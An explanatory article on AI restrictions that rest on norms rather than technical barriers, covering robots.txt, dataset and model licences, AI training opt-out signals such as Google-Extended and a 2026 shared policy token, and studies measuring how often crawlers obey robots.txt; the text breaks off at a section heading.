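# AI restrictions that rest on norms rather than technical enforcement

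## What does it mean for an AI restriction to rest on norms?

A norm-based restriction is a stated limit that a person or company can break but is expected to respect. Many limits on building and using artificial intelligence take this form. Website owners publish a text file, robots.txt, listing the pages that automated visitors may request. Researchers attach licences to the collections of text and images used to train AI models. Companies that release a model for download forbid certain uses of it, and companies that run models on their own servers set similar rules for their customers.

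The alternative to relying on norms is hard enforcement, which uses a technical barrier, such as a password on a web page, to make the forbidden act impossible or difficult whatever the other party intends. Legal backing is distinct from both. It means a law, contract or property right lets someone seek a penalty after a person has broken the restriction.

### Voluntary, legally backed, technically enforced

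The word "voluntary" causes much of the confusion, because people use it both for rules that can be broken and for rules that carry no penalty when broken. For example, a driver can pass a 25 mph sign at 40 mph and still get a fine. A speed bump physically slows the same driver, although, as Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* points out, it may also lead to deaths by delaying ambulances.

Restrictions differ in whether anything prevents the forbidden act and whether anyone can penalise it afterwards. A restriction can have one of these protections without the other. A photo library's licence is legally enforceable, but often no barrier stops people from violating it. A website may throttle a crawler that is breaking no law. A subscription archive of copyrighted articles has both kinds of protection, and a polite request about uncopyrighted facts may have neither.

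In December 2025, a US court had to distinguish a norm from a technical barrier. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and IGN, alleged that OpenAI's crawler had copied its pages despite robots.txt instructions to stay out. One of its claims relied on a statute against circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Judge Sidney Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI*, dismissed that claim. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign because a crawler can reach the page just by disregarding the request, which is not circumvention. Ziff Davis's copyright infringement claims stayed in the case, so the copying could still be found unlawful.

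Stein also distinguished a 2007 decision that treated robots.txt as a technological measure. In that case, the file had prevented people from viewing archived pages through the Wayback Machine, an archive of old websites. Whether robots.txt is a request or part of a barrier therefore depends on what the surrounding software does with it. In *RFC 9309*, the technical standard for robots.txt, Koster, Illyes and colleagues describe rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and advise site owners who want real access control to use something like a login.

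### Lessig's four regulators

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supplied the usual frame for thinking about this. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, argued that four kinds of constraint regulate behaviour, online and off:

- **Law:** a government threatens punishment after the fact.
- **Norms:** a community punishes after the fact, through criticism or exclusion. People also absorb norms and follow them without any threat.
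- **Markets:** price limits what people can do at the moment they want to do it.
- **Architecture:** the built world, or online the software and hardware, makes some acts possible and others impossible.

Law and norms mostly work through later consequences, while price and architecture constrain people immediately. As Lessig put it, "one doesn't walk through a brick wall only to be punished later on." James Grimmelmann, in *Regulation by Software* (2005), disputed one part of the scheme, the treatment of software as a kind of physical architecture. However software is classified, a login page still takes effect before the visitor gets in.

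A company that wants to copy a newspaper's archive to train a model can be constrained in four ways. Copyright law may expose it to a lawsuit. Norms give it a reason to respect the newspaper's robots.txt, since other publishers and engineers may object if it does not. The market sets the price of access. Architecture, such as a login page or a filter, blocks the company's crawler.

The four also affect one another. In Lessig's example, a government that wants people to smoke less can ban smoking, tax cigarettes, pay for advertisements that change attitudes, or make manufacturers reduce the nicotine. Each of these measures uses law, but only the ban acts on smokers directly. The others work through the market, norms and the design of the product. A norm-based restriction can therefore still involve law. A licence term counts as norm-based here because the user is able to break it, even if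 a court would later award damages.

Lessig thought norms might be the best regulator in a small, closely knit community, with law or markets as second-best substitutes once the community loosens. His point applies to robots.txt, which dates from 1994, when the web was young. Three decades later, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied 40 days of traffic to their university's websites from 130 self-declared bots and many anonymous ones, whose operators are hard to shame because nobody can identify them.

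### Crawlers, models and permissions

A crawler is a program that visits websites and downloads their content. It identifies itself by a user agent, a name that its operator chooses and that can be false. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of AI crawler, and OpenAI operates one of each. GPTBot is a training crawler, which collects pages for building models. ChatGPT-User is a user-triggered fetcher, which retrieves a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question. OAI-SearchBot indexes pages for a search engine. A site owner may welcome one and object to another.

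Training data is the material a model learns from. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model produces useful output. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes weights as capturing what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

This is why it matters how a developer releases a model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own machines, where the developer can't see their requests. The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers, and customers send their requests there, so the provider can inspect requests, refuse some of them and close accounts.

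Licences and contracts also differ, though one document is often both. A licence is permission from the owner of a right. For example, copying a photograph may infringe copyright, but a licence makes the copying lawful within stated limits. A person who exceeds those limits may be infringing even if they never promised anything. A contract is a set of promises that a court will enforce between the parties who made them. Someone who gets a file from a third party may have made no promise to its original publisher, but any copyright the publisher holds still applies.

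The *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, combines a copyright permission with a promise. It permits users to copy, modify and distribute the model, and its list of forbidden uses begins "You agree not to".

### One photograph, four restrictions

Suppose a photographer posts a picture on a personal website. The picture can pass into a dataset, then into the training of a model, and then into a commercial service, and a different party sets the rule at each step.

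| Restriction | Who sets it | Who must obey | Who could notice a breach | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website's robots.txt | Whoever controls the site | Nobody, on the strength of the file alone; it is a request to crawlers | The site's operator, from server logs | Blocking, public complaint, perhaps a copyright suit |
| Dataset licence | The dataset's publisher | People who copy or adapt the dataset | The publisher, if someone reveals the use | A legal claim, if the publisher holds rights in the dataset |
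| Model licence | The model's rights holders | People who use the model or pass it on | The licensor, if the misuse becomes public | A copyright or contract claim |
| Service policy | The provider | Its customers | The provider, if it monitors requests | Suspension or loss of access |

**The website.** The photographer can set a rule in robots.txt only if they know the file exists and can edit it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of it. The rule also covers a location rather than the picture itself. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that a work at several web addresses needs a separate opt-out at each one. If a gallery posts a copy, the gallery's settings govern that copy. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* describes markers that sit inside an image file and travel with it, which solves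 the location problem, but these markers are still requests that a scraper can ignore.

LAION, a non-profit research group, published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image links with accompanying text. LAION explains in *Questions, answered* that it did no crawling of its own and instead used pages gathered by another organisation, Common Crawl, which respected robots.txt. If the photographer had already excluded Common Crawl's crawler, the picture's address on that site should not have entered the list this way, but otherwise it could have. Each user of the dataset then downloads the pictures again from the original sites, so the photographer now depends on the conduct of people who had no part in the original crawl.

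The dataset's licence does little for the photographer, because it covers only the list of web addresses. In *Suggestion*, the Hugging Face user adamhrv complained that labelling one such dataset with an open Creative Commons licence was misleading because the images had their own copyright problems. LAION offers to remove entries that contain a person's image or other personal data, but only from copies it controls. It cannot recall old versions that circulate through file-sharing networks.

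LAION faced the same limit with a more serious problem in December 2023, when a Stanford researcher reported 1,008 links in LAION-5B to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset and later released a cleaned version behind a form that asks for the user's affiliation and consent (LAION, 2024). The form is a modest barrier for new users, but LAION could only urge people who already had the old files to delete or clean them.

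According to the DeepLearning.AI article *LAION Roars*, Stability AI's founder used a subset of two billion LAION-5B images to train Stable Diffusion. The model's licence expressly excludes the training data from its scope, so it does not carry over the photographer's wishes. It forbids certain uses of the finished model, such as harassing others or giving medical advice, and anyone who distributes the model must pass those restrictions on. The photographer is not the licensor, so an objection to the training itself would have to rest on copyright or some other right. The licensor reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but a person running the downloaded weights on a private computer never has to contact it again.

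Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids customers to violate intellectual property or privacy rights, among many other things. It applies to people who use the company's technology through a hosted platform and to those who run the weights themselves. The stated penalty is suspension or termination of access to the company's products and services. This stops a customer who depends on Stability AI's servers, but one who has the weights on their own machine loses only the account and still has a working model. The company can then pursue a legal claim if it learns of the breach.

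### Counting compliance

A compliance rate is the share of observed opportunities to break a rule in which the rule was kept. What counts as an opportunity is a choice, and it can change the result completely. Take an invented log from four websites, each of which has closed some of its pages to all bots:

| Bot | Website | Requests | Requests for closed pages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alder | North | 60 | 0 |
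| Alder | East | 20 | 0 |
| Birch | South | 10 | 0 |
| Cedar | East | 4 | 4 |
| Cedar | South | 3 | 3 |
| Dogwood | West | 3 | 3 |

Of the 100 requests, 90 followed the rules, a compliance rate of 90%. Two of the four bots, Alder and Birch, never broke the rules, so the rate by bot is 50%. Only one of the four websites, North, had no violations, so the rate by website is 25%. The 90% figure mostly reflects Alder's behavior, because Alder made 80 of the requests. The rate by website is more useful to a publisher who wants to know whether robots.txt will keep every bot out of its closed pages.

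Published studies count compliance in different ways. Liu and colleagues counted by crawler, testing each one on their own sites and recording whether it respected robots.txt. Kim and colleagues calculated a ratio for each bot and then averaged the ratios within categories. They gave more weight to bots that made more requests because some bots never complied but appeared fewer than ten times. In the invented log, that weighting produces the 90% figure, and a plain average across the four bots produces 50%.

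Whether a bot appears to follow a rule also depends on how compliance is measured. In the strictest test by Kim and colleagues, robots.txt disallowed the whole site for most bots, and a bot's score was the number of times it fetched robots.txt divided by its total requests. A bot that read the file and left scored 1, while one that read it once and then fetched nine pages scored 0.1. A bot that stayed away because it remembered an earlier copy of the file would not appear in the log, so its compliance would not be counted.

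Some apparent compliance is also coincidence. When Kim and colleagues asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, many were already that slow, so the researchers compared each bot's behaviour before and after asking. False names are harder to correct for. If a scraper calls itself Googlebot, its violations are logged as Google's, so counts of each bot's violations are only as reliable as the names in the log.

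## How do websites tell AI crawlers what they may not take?

Most websites use robots.txt, a file kept at a fixed address such as example.com/robots.txt. A crawler that follows the convention reads it before requesting other pages. The file began as a way to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch. Publishers and AI companies are now trying to make it also cover how the pages are used afterwards, which is harder to express and check.

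### How a crawler reads robots.txt

Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, proposed robots.txt in 1994, when some crawlers were swamping servers with rapid requests. Others were fetching temporary pages or triggering scripts, such as ones that recorded votes. Koster's format needed only two kinds of line: `User-agent`, which names a crawler, and `Disallow`, which gives the start of any address the crawler should avoid. Later versions added `Allow`, for exceptions. Crawler operators followed the convention informally for 28 years before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 9309 in September 2022.

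A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group names one or more crawlers and then lists rules for them. Under RFC 9309, a crawler should read the file in this order:

1. Find the group with its own name. If there is one, follow it and ignore the groups for other crawlers.
2. If there is no such group, follow the one for `*`, the wildcard. If that is missing too, every page is open.
3. Within the group, find the rules that match the start of the page's address. The longest match wins, whatever order the rules are in. `Allow` wins a tie, and a page that matches no rule is open.

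Suppose a cooking website publishes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/public/
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's training crawler, ClaudeBot is Anthropic's, and Googlebot collects pages for Google Search. The file gives each of them different permissions:

| Page | GPTBot | Googlebot | ClaudeBot |
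|---|---|---|---|
| /recipes/soup.html | No | Yes | Yes |
| /press/logo.png | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| /members/forum.html | No | Yes | No |
| /drafts/cake.html | No | No | Yes |
| /drafts/public/pie.html | No | Yes | Yes |

GPTBot may fetch the logo because `/press/` is a longer match than `/`. Googlebot may fetch the members' forum, which the owner probably didn't intend. Googlebot has its own group, so the wildcard group doesn't apply to it, and the owner would have to repeat the `/members/` rule in Googlebot's group. ClaudeBot has no group, so it follows the wildcard group and may collect nearly the whole site, including all the recipes, even though the owner has refused GPTBot, another company's training crawler.

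Under RFC 9309, a crawler may fetch anything if a site has no robots.txt file, but it must assume that the whole site is closed if a server error keeps it from reading the file. Crawlers may keep a copy of the file and should normally refresh it within 24 hours, so a new rule can take a day to have an effect.

### Refusing a use without refusing collection

A site owner may want to appear in Google Search but stay out of Google's AI training. Blocking Googlebot would keep the site out of both. Google therefore offers Google-Extended, a name that the owner can put on a `User-agent` line. No crawler uses that name; according to Google's list of crawlers, its ordinary crawlers fetch the site, and the name governs only what Google does with the pages.

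*Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) says an owner can refuse both the training of Google's Gemini models and grounding this way. In grounding, software retrieves web pages and gives them to a model as material for an answer. The refusal applies to grounding in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses, but not to AI Overviews or AI Mode, the AI-written answers inside Google Search. Apple offers a similar name, Applebot-Extended, which lets owners refuse AI training without leaving Apple's search features.

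Names like Google-Extended let website owners refuse AI training without blocking a search crawler, but it is difficult for owners to check whether companies comply. If GPTBot fetches a page despite being disallowed, the request appears in the server's log. Disallowing Google-Extended doesn't stop Googlebot from fetching the same pages, so the log looks the same whether or not Google later trains on them. The owner has to trust Google not to use its stored copies for training.

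### One name per crawler

An owner who wants to refuse all AI training has to find and list the name of every training crawler. Large companies each run several bots. Anthropic's help page about crawling lists ClaudeBot for training, Claude-User for fetching pages at a user's request and Claude-SearchBot for improving search results. OpenAI's three bots have much the same roles. An owner who wants to appear in AI search results but not in training data has to know what each bot is for.

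Crawler names also change. Google's *Changelog* for its crawler documentation shows that in July 2026 the company renamed the bot for its NotebookLM research tool. In November it documented twelve more user agents that were already visiting websites. Most of the twelve have nothing to do with AI training, but a website owner who sees them in a server log has to work out which ones do.

Opting out by name also has limits. Anthropic asks owners to put a file on every subdomain they want to exclude, so a rule at example.com does not cover blog.example.com. It treats a block on ClaudeBot as a request to leave the site's future material out of its training data, which does not address pages it collected earlier. A new company's crawler also starts visiting sites before anyone has listed it.

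A site owner can use the wildcard in robots.txt to disallow all crawlers, then name the few that are welcome. This covers new crawlers, provided they obey, but it also shuts out small search engines, archives and researchers whose bots the owner never thought about.

### Stating a purpose instead

Several groups have tried to let owners write down the use they object to rather than the name of each bot.

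The IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences for this purpose in early 2025. Its members have been developing two documents. One is a vocabulary, which defines uses such as AI training. The other, the attachment draft, specifies how to connect a preference to a page. In the version from October 2025, IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), an owner could refuse training by adding a line to robots.txt:

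```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

A website owner can let any crawler fetch pages but use a `Content-Usage` statement to ask that nobody train AI on them. A server can also send this statement with each page or image it delivers.

Progress on the vocabulary has been slow. Keller and Thomson (2026) noted in their August draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary* that its contents did not reflect the working group's consensus. Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that the group has nearly settled what "AI training" means and has provisionally agreed on most of a definition of "search". She says members still disagree about a looser category that includes grounding and other uses of a page after training.

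Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for millions of sites, launched its own version, Content Signals, in September 2025. It covers three uses: `search`, `ai-train` and `ai-input`, which means feeding a page to a model to produce an answer. An owner who accepts search but refuses training writes `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`. Leaving out `ai-input` expresses no view about it, because Cloudflare wanted owners to be able to state one preference without deciding on the others. In its standard text, Cloudflare also reminds crawler operators that the signals may carry legal weight in some countries. A proposal based on Content Signals went to the IETF in October 2025 as *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), a draft due to expire the following April.

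Really Simple Licensing lets website owners set a price for the use of their work. A group of publishers and web companies, including Reddit, Yahoo and Medium, backed its launch in September 2025. The owner adds a `License` line to robots.txt with the address of a second file, which contains machine-readable terms. These might allow free use with attribution, or charge a fee for each crawl or each time a model uses the work in an answer. A crawler can still take the page without paying unless the site blocks it.

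All three schemes depend on crawler operators updating their software. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's parser, the program that interprets robots.txt, discards lines it doesn't recognise. A parser that doesn't recognise the third line of the `Content-Usage` example above applies only `Allow: /` and ignores the owner's refusal.

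### Kelley's proposal

On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft to the AI Preferences group that avoids new kinds of line altogether. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, puts the purpose where a crawler's name would normally go. The draft gives this example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Kelley calls `__usage_ai-training` a policy token. It stands for the act of training AI, whichever company does it, rather than for a particular crawler. The group disallows training on the whole site except the press kit, where it expresses a preference in favour. As usual, the longest match wins, so the `/press-kit/` rule overrides the `/` rule for pages in that folder.

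Existing parsers can read this group because its name, `__usage_ai-training`, contains only letters, hyphens and underscores, which RFC 9309 allows in a crawler's name. A company can use its current parser to check whether a crawler with that name could fetch a given page. If it couldn't, the company leaves the page out of its training data. A company that doesn't recognize the name will skip the group as rules for another bot, so adding it does no harm.

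The design also avoids the problem in the cooking website's file, where giving Googlebot its own group accidentally released it from the wildcard's rule about the members' forum. A group for the policy token can't have this effect, because no crawler will follow it in place of the wildcard group. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, one of the draft's goals is to let owners express a preference without restating their existing rules.

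A crawler without its own group follows the wildcard group, but the wildcard never applies to the token. This is because owners have been writing wildcard groups since 1994 for other purposes, such as keeping bots out of shopping baskets and duplicate pages or welcoming all visitors. If those groups applied to the token, software would interpret millions of old files as preferences about AI training, many of them in favour.

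A robots.txt file expresses a shared preference for or against AI training only if it has a `__usage_ai-training` group. Sasson notes that nothing already in a site's robots.txt counts as such a preference, so every owner who wants to state one has to add the group. Without it, each company is left to follow its own crawler rules, policies and legal obligations.

### What the four companies promised

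Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the day Kelley submitted the draft, and Anthropic published its own commitment dated the same day, but their promises differed.

| Company | When it will follow the signal | What happens to its existing controls |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Began on 30 October 2026, with a gradual rollout | A rule naming ClaudeBot takes priority |
| Google | 2027 | A rule naming Google-Extended takes priority |
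| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | New settings replace older page-level instructions |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Existing crawler rules still apply |

Anthropic says on its help page that it has begun recognising the signal and will extend this to all its services over time. According to Rijo's report, published a day after the announcements, the company gave no date. Anthropic also treats a rule that names ClaudeBot as more specific than the shared signal. If an owner wrote a group of rules years ago that lets ClaudeBot fetch the recipes, and now adds a general refusal of training, then under Anthropic's wording ClaudeBot may keep collecting them for training until the owner changes the older group.

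Google will treat a refusal under the new token as if the owner had disallowed Google-Extended, unless the file mentions Google-Extended separately. Google-Extended covers grounding as well as training, so an owner who objects only to training will also be excluded from the web sources that the Gemini apps use for answers. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a post by Google's John Mueller saying that sites can remain eligible for those answers by explicitly allowing Google-Extended. Doing so also permits training, so Google's two controls give the owner no way to accept Gemini grounding and refuse Gemini training. Mueller's post gave the start date only as 2027, but Rijo found "early 2027" in a note that Google added to its crawler documentation the same day.

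Microsoft went further and separated AI training from grounding AI answers in search results. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that a site owner will be able to refuse training while letting Microsoft's Copilot assistant cite the site. A middle setting allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the grounding services it provides to others. None of these choices affects ordinary Bing rankings.

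Press reports give several dates for Microsoft's change because it happens in steps. Some sites currently limit Microsoft's AI use through `NoArchive` and `NoCache`, older instructions attached to individual pages. From 15 December 2026, eligible sites that use these instructions can set temporary grounding preferences in Bing's tools for website owners. Microsoft starts following the new preferences on 1 February 2027. Owners who rely on the old instructions have until 1 March to switch if they want to keep their restrictions. The temporary preferences expire on 30 September.

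OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* is the vaguest of the commitments. OpenAI calls the effort voluntary, promises details later and invites other AI providers to join. It doesn't explain what will happen when a rule for GPTBot conflicts with the shared signal.

Meta was not among the companies that announced support on 30 October. A website owner who wants to refuse Meta's training crawler still has to name it, as meta-externalagent. In 2025, Meta had also declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to respecting machine-readable preferences.

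### Objections to the shared signal

As far as robots.txt is concerned, the signal allows AI training unless a site's owner refuses it. Many people with something to protect, including most of the artists Liu and colleagues surveyed, don't know that the file exists. A defender of the draft can answer that a file format only records preferences, and that legislators and courts should decide what companies may do when no preference is recorded. This is a fair defence of the format but a weaker one of the companies, which could ask before training on a site that has expressed no view.

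Cooper's main complaint is that the draft doesn't cover search or the use of pages in live answers. She argues that the AI industry has shifted its attention from training towards these uses. Google and Microsoft together control almost the whole web search market, and the working group had mostly agreed on a definition of search. The two companies could have backed a second token for search, which would have made it simple for sites everywhere to allow search but refuse training.

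Google replies that the IETF has a definition to offer for training, while discussion of the rest continues. Google also has a separate opt-out for AI features in its search engine. When it began introducing that control in June 2026, *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) reported that site owners did not yet have the click data they needed to decide whether to use it. Microsoft has its grounding settings. These controls address part of the complaint, but each works for only one company, so an owner who cares about live answers must again manage every provider separately.

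A third weakness is that a developer can obtain pages without visiting the original site, by buying or downloading a dataset that somebody else has compiled. Its crawler then has no reason to read the site's robots.txt. In principle the policy token handles this better than a crawler's name does, because it refers to training rather than fetching. A developer could check the robots.txt file for every address in a dataset before using the data. Neither OpenAI in its post nor Anthropic on its help page promises to do this, and the check would still miss copies of a page on other people's sites.

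Four of the largest AI and search companies said they would use Kelley's draft before the IETF working group had considered it. The IETF lists the draft as an individual submission that it has not endorsed and that has no formal standing. Cooper notes that anyone can submit such a draft and that people submit more than 1,000 a year. The working group has adopted the vocabulary and attachment drafts, meaning that its members reached rough consensus to pursue them. If enough site owners add the new group from Kelley's draft to their files, it could become the standard in practice whatever the working group decides.

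The companies say they will keep working with the IETF, and Google says the draft reflects feedback from publishers, civil society groups and regulators. Cooper is sceptical that OpenAI will, since it has contributed little to the working group so far. She accepts that Kelley's approach has a practical advantage over the attachment draft, because crawlers already in operation could read it sooner. The history of robots.txt also gives some support for acting before formal approval, since the file was in use for nearly three decades before the IETF standardised it, and waiting would have left site owners with nothing in the meantime. But Koster's convention was mostly about which pages a bot should fetch, while the present dispute is partly about which uses of a page an owner can refuse. The companies have made that choice for now by moving first on training alone.

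### How many sites opt out

Opting out quickly became common. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, in *Consent in Crisis* (2024), examined 14,000 web domains that supply popular AI training datasets, including C4, a large collection of web text. Between 2023 and 2024, full robots.txt restrictions grew to cover about 5% of the text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources, the ones a developer would most like to have.

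Longpre and colleagues also read the sites' terms of service, which restricted crawling for 45% of C4. Many owners had therefore objected in legal language that crawlers do not read, but not in robots.txt. The researchers also found sharp differences in how sites treated different AI developers, as one would expect when owners have to refuse each crawler by name.

More recent counts depend heavily on which sites are in the sample. BuzzStream, a marketing software company, checked 100 leading British and American news sites around the end of 2025 and found that 79% disallowed at least one AI training crawler. The share across the whole web is surely much lower, since most small sites never edit robots.txt. A service provider can edit the file for its customers. When Cloudflare launched Content Signals, more than 3.8 million domains were already using its managed robots.txt service to refuse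 AI training.

The different kinds of opt-out are hard to add up because owners who use one often don't use another. IPTC says this is partly because they have different audiences. For example, robots.txt is meant for crawlers, while markers inside an image are meant for whoever handles the image later. Some markers can also grant permission for training, so counting every marker as an opt-out would overstate the total.

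Counts of opt-outs may also understate how many owners object. PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do* cites a January 2026 study from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School, which found that publishers who blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost 23% of their total traffic. Total traffic can include bots, so the loss of human readers may have been smaller. Even so, a publisher that depends on advertising could object to AI training but decide it can't afford to block the crawlers.

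## How often do crawlers obey robots.txt?

Training crawlers from the best-known AI companies usually obey a robots.txt file that bars them from an entire website. Programs that fetch a page to answer a user's question obey less reliably, and many small scrapers and scripts never read the file. Published overall compliance rates range from 26% to 98.5%, largely because they cover different bots, counted in different ways.

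### The Duke University experiment

Kim and colleagues at Duke University ran the most detailed test. In February and March 2025 they logged about 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites. They grouped requests that one visitor made in quick succession, which left about 762,000 visits. Bots with recognisable names made 42% of these visits.

The experiment itself used just one of the 36 sites, a busy one. Support staff put up four versions of its robots.txt file for two weeks each, starting with the university's normal file in January. The researchers then gave each bot a compliance ratio between 0 and 1 for each of the three stricter versions:

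| Version | What the file asked of most bots | Compliance ratio | Average |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Normal file | Stay out of two error pages and a secure area | None; used for comparison | |
| 1 | Wait 30 seconds between requests | Gaps of at least 30 seconds ÷ all gaps | 0.618 |
| 2 | Fetch only pages under `/page-data/` | Requests for robots.txt or `/page-data/` ÷ all requests | 0.314 |
| 3 | Fetch nothing | Requests for robots.txt ÷ all requests | 0.261 |

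For example, a bot that makes requests at 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100 seconds scores 0.5 under version 1, because two of the four gaps between its requests last at least 30 seconds. At the university's request, versions 2 and 3 exempted eight bots, including Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot.

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey strict rules than mild ones. The average scores do fall in that order, but the score for the delay rule is probably too high because many bots were already that slow without it. In their before-and-after comparison of 27 bots, only six waited significantly more often once the rule was in place. The six included GPTBot and two general programming tools, python-requests and Go-http-client. These tools don't read robots.txt unless somebody writes code to make them, so their improvement may just mean that different people were running different scripts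 that fortnight.

The researchers also scored compliance generously. They counted a visitor that made only one request as fully compliant, even though there was no gap between requests to measure. They measured gaps separately for each IP address, so a crawler using several addresses at once could score well even if its requests reached the site seconds apart.

### What the average hides

Under the total ban, most bots either obeyed or continued much as before, so few scored near the average of 0.261. Of the 28 bots with individual scores, eleven scored above 0.9 and the other seventeen scored below 0.4.

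An operator's public promise to respect robots.txt was a fairly good guide to whether its bot obeyed the file. The researchers counted 18 bots whose operators had made such a promise. All eleven high scorers were among these 18, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot, which each scored 1.000. None of the ten bots without a known promise scored above 0.4, and Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, scored 0.028.

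Seven bots scored badly despite a promise to obey robots.txt. Three of them, Iframely, MicrosoftPreview and SkypeUriPreview, make previews of links that people share, so a person's action usually prompts the visit. Another was Yandex's search crawler, which seems to be one of the eight bots the university exempted. Apple's Applebot scored 0.043, which the second study below helps explain.

The overall average is low mainly because of obscure traffic. Headless browsers, which programs run without a visible window, scored 0.011. A miscellaneous category that includes programming tools and link previewers scored 0.016. The three categories of AI bot did much better, averaging about 0.72 when weighted by requests, the method Kim and colleagues used.

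That weighting makes disobedience look more common than it is among bots, because a bot that obeys a ban makes few requests. Suppose nine bots each read robots.txt once and leave, while a tenth ignores the file and fetches 91 pages. Nine of the ten bots obeyed, but the weighted average is 0.09 because only 9 of the 100 requests were for robots.txt. The average is a reasonable measure of the traffic a server has to handle under a ban, but a poor measure of how many crawler operators respect one.

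The search-engine category scored 0.186 under the ban, although each of the five search crawlers with individual scores got at least 0.363. Some other crawler must have lowered the category's score, possibly the exempted ones, which had permission to fetch pages, or YisouSpider, a very active Chinese search crawler with no individual score. But leaving out the entire category would raise the overall average only to about 0.32.

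The researchers also dropped any bot that visited fewer than five times under any version of the file. This filter would have excluded a crawler that read the ban twice in two weeks and fetched nothing else, so it may have removed some of the most compliant bots.

Bots using false names seem to have had a small effect. When a well-known bot's visits came almost entirely from one network, Kim and colleagues treated the occasional visits from another as possible impostors. They found possible impostors for 18 bots, but these made few visits, such as 33 of the 9,103 under Googlebot's name and 381 of the 15,132 under the name of Baidu's search crawler. The university already filters out some suspected impostors, so other websites may see more of them.

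### Reading the file is not obeying it

During the total ban, 15 of 47 bots never requested robots.txt. A few may have relied on a stored copy, but most of those that Kim and colleagues list kept fetching pages. On three other university sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week. This second result is harder to interpret because a bot that didn't visit at all one week would fall short of weekly checking even though it had no reason to check the file.

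The share of requests that go to robots.txt also doesn't show how often crawlers obey it. A figure attributed to ScalePost, a content-licensing company, puts that share at only 0.15%, which could be misread as near-total neglect. A crawler that reads the file once a day and then fetches 999 permitted pages sends 0.1% of its requests to robots.txt and breaks no rule. If another crawler read the file before fetching each forbidden page, half its requests would be for robots.txt even though it ignored the rules. Measuring disobedience requires comparing the pages a bot fetched with the rules that applied to it.

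### A smaller test with a better result

Liu and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago, made that comparison on two small websites built for the purpose. One site's robots.txt used the wildcard to exclude every crawler, and the other's excluded AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from pages they controlled and recorded which crawlers visited from September 2024 to March 2025.

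Nine AI crawlers visited the researchers' test pages, and seven of them obeyed robots.txt. Bytespider read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which is meant to fetch pages only at a user's request, visited once without reading the file. The researchers had not asked ChatGPT to visit and could not explain why it did.

Six bots appear in the results of both studies, and for five of them the findings are close:

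| Bot | Duke score under a total ban | San Diego and Chicago result |
|---|---:|---|
| GPTBot | 1.000 | Obeyed |
| ClaudeBot | 1.000 | Obeyed |
| Amazonbot | 1.000 | Obeyed |
| ChatGPT-User | 1.000 | Obeyed when researchers prompted it; one unexplained visit |
| Bytespider | 0.028 | Read the file, then disobeyed |
| Applebot | 0.043 | Obeyed |

The difference over Applebot probably comes from how the two teams wrote their files. Apple tells website owners that if a robots.txt file names Googlebot but not Applebot, Applebot will follow Googlebot's rules. The Duke file named Googlebot to exempt it and didn't mention Applebot. Applebot would therefore have followed the same exemption, and its behaviour barely changed under the ban. Under RFC 9309 it should have followed the wildcard group, so the low score is fair by that standard, but Apple was keeping to its own published rule.

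The two studies give different impressions mostly because they include different bots. Liu and colleagues studied AI crawlers, most of which belonged to large companies, and counted each crawler once. Kim and colleagues included every bot with a recognisable name and gave most weight to the busiest. Both studies suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic respected complete bans on training crawlers in early 2025.

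Smaller operators did far worse. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues also tested apps from ChatGPT's app store, many of which fetch web pages using other companies' crawlers. They asked these apps to visit their own sites and identified 23 crawlers. Only one read and obeyed robots.txt. Twenty never requested the file, one usually didn't, and one had a bug that made it look for the file incorrectly.

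Crawlers like these matter because AI companies can buy web content from other firms. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* describes a report by the media analyst Matthew Scott Goldstein, who identified 21 vendors that scrape websites and sell the content, and more than 70 companies that pay them. The compliance rates for GPTBot and ClaudeBot don't cover pages that an AI developer buys from such vendors.

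### Closing part of a site

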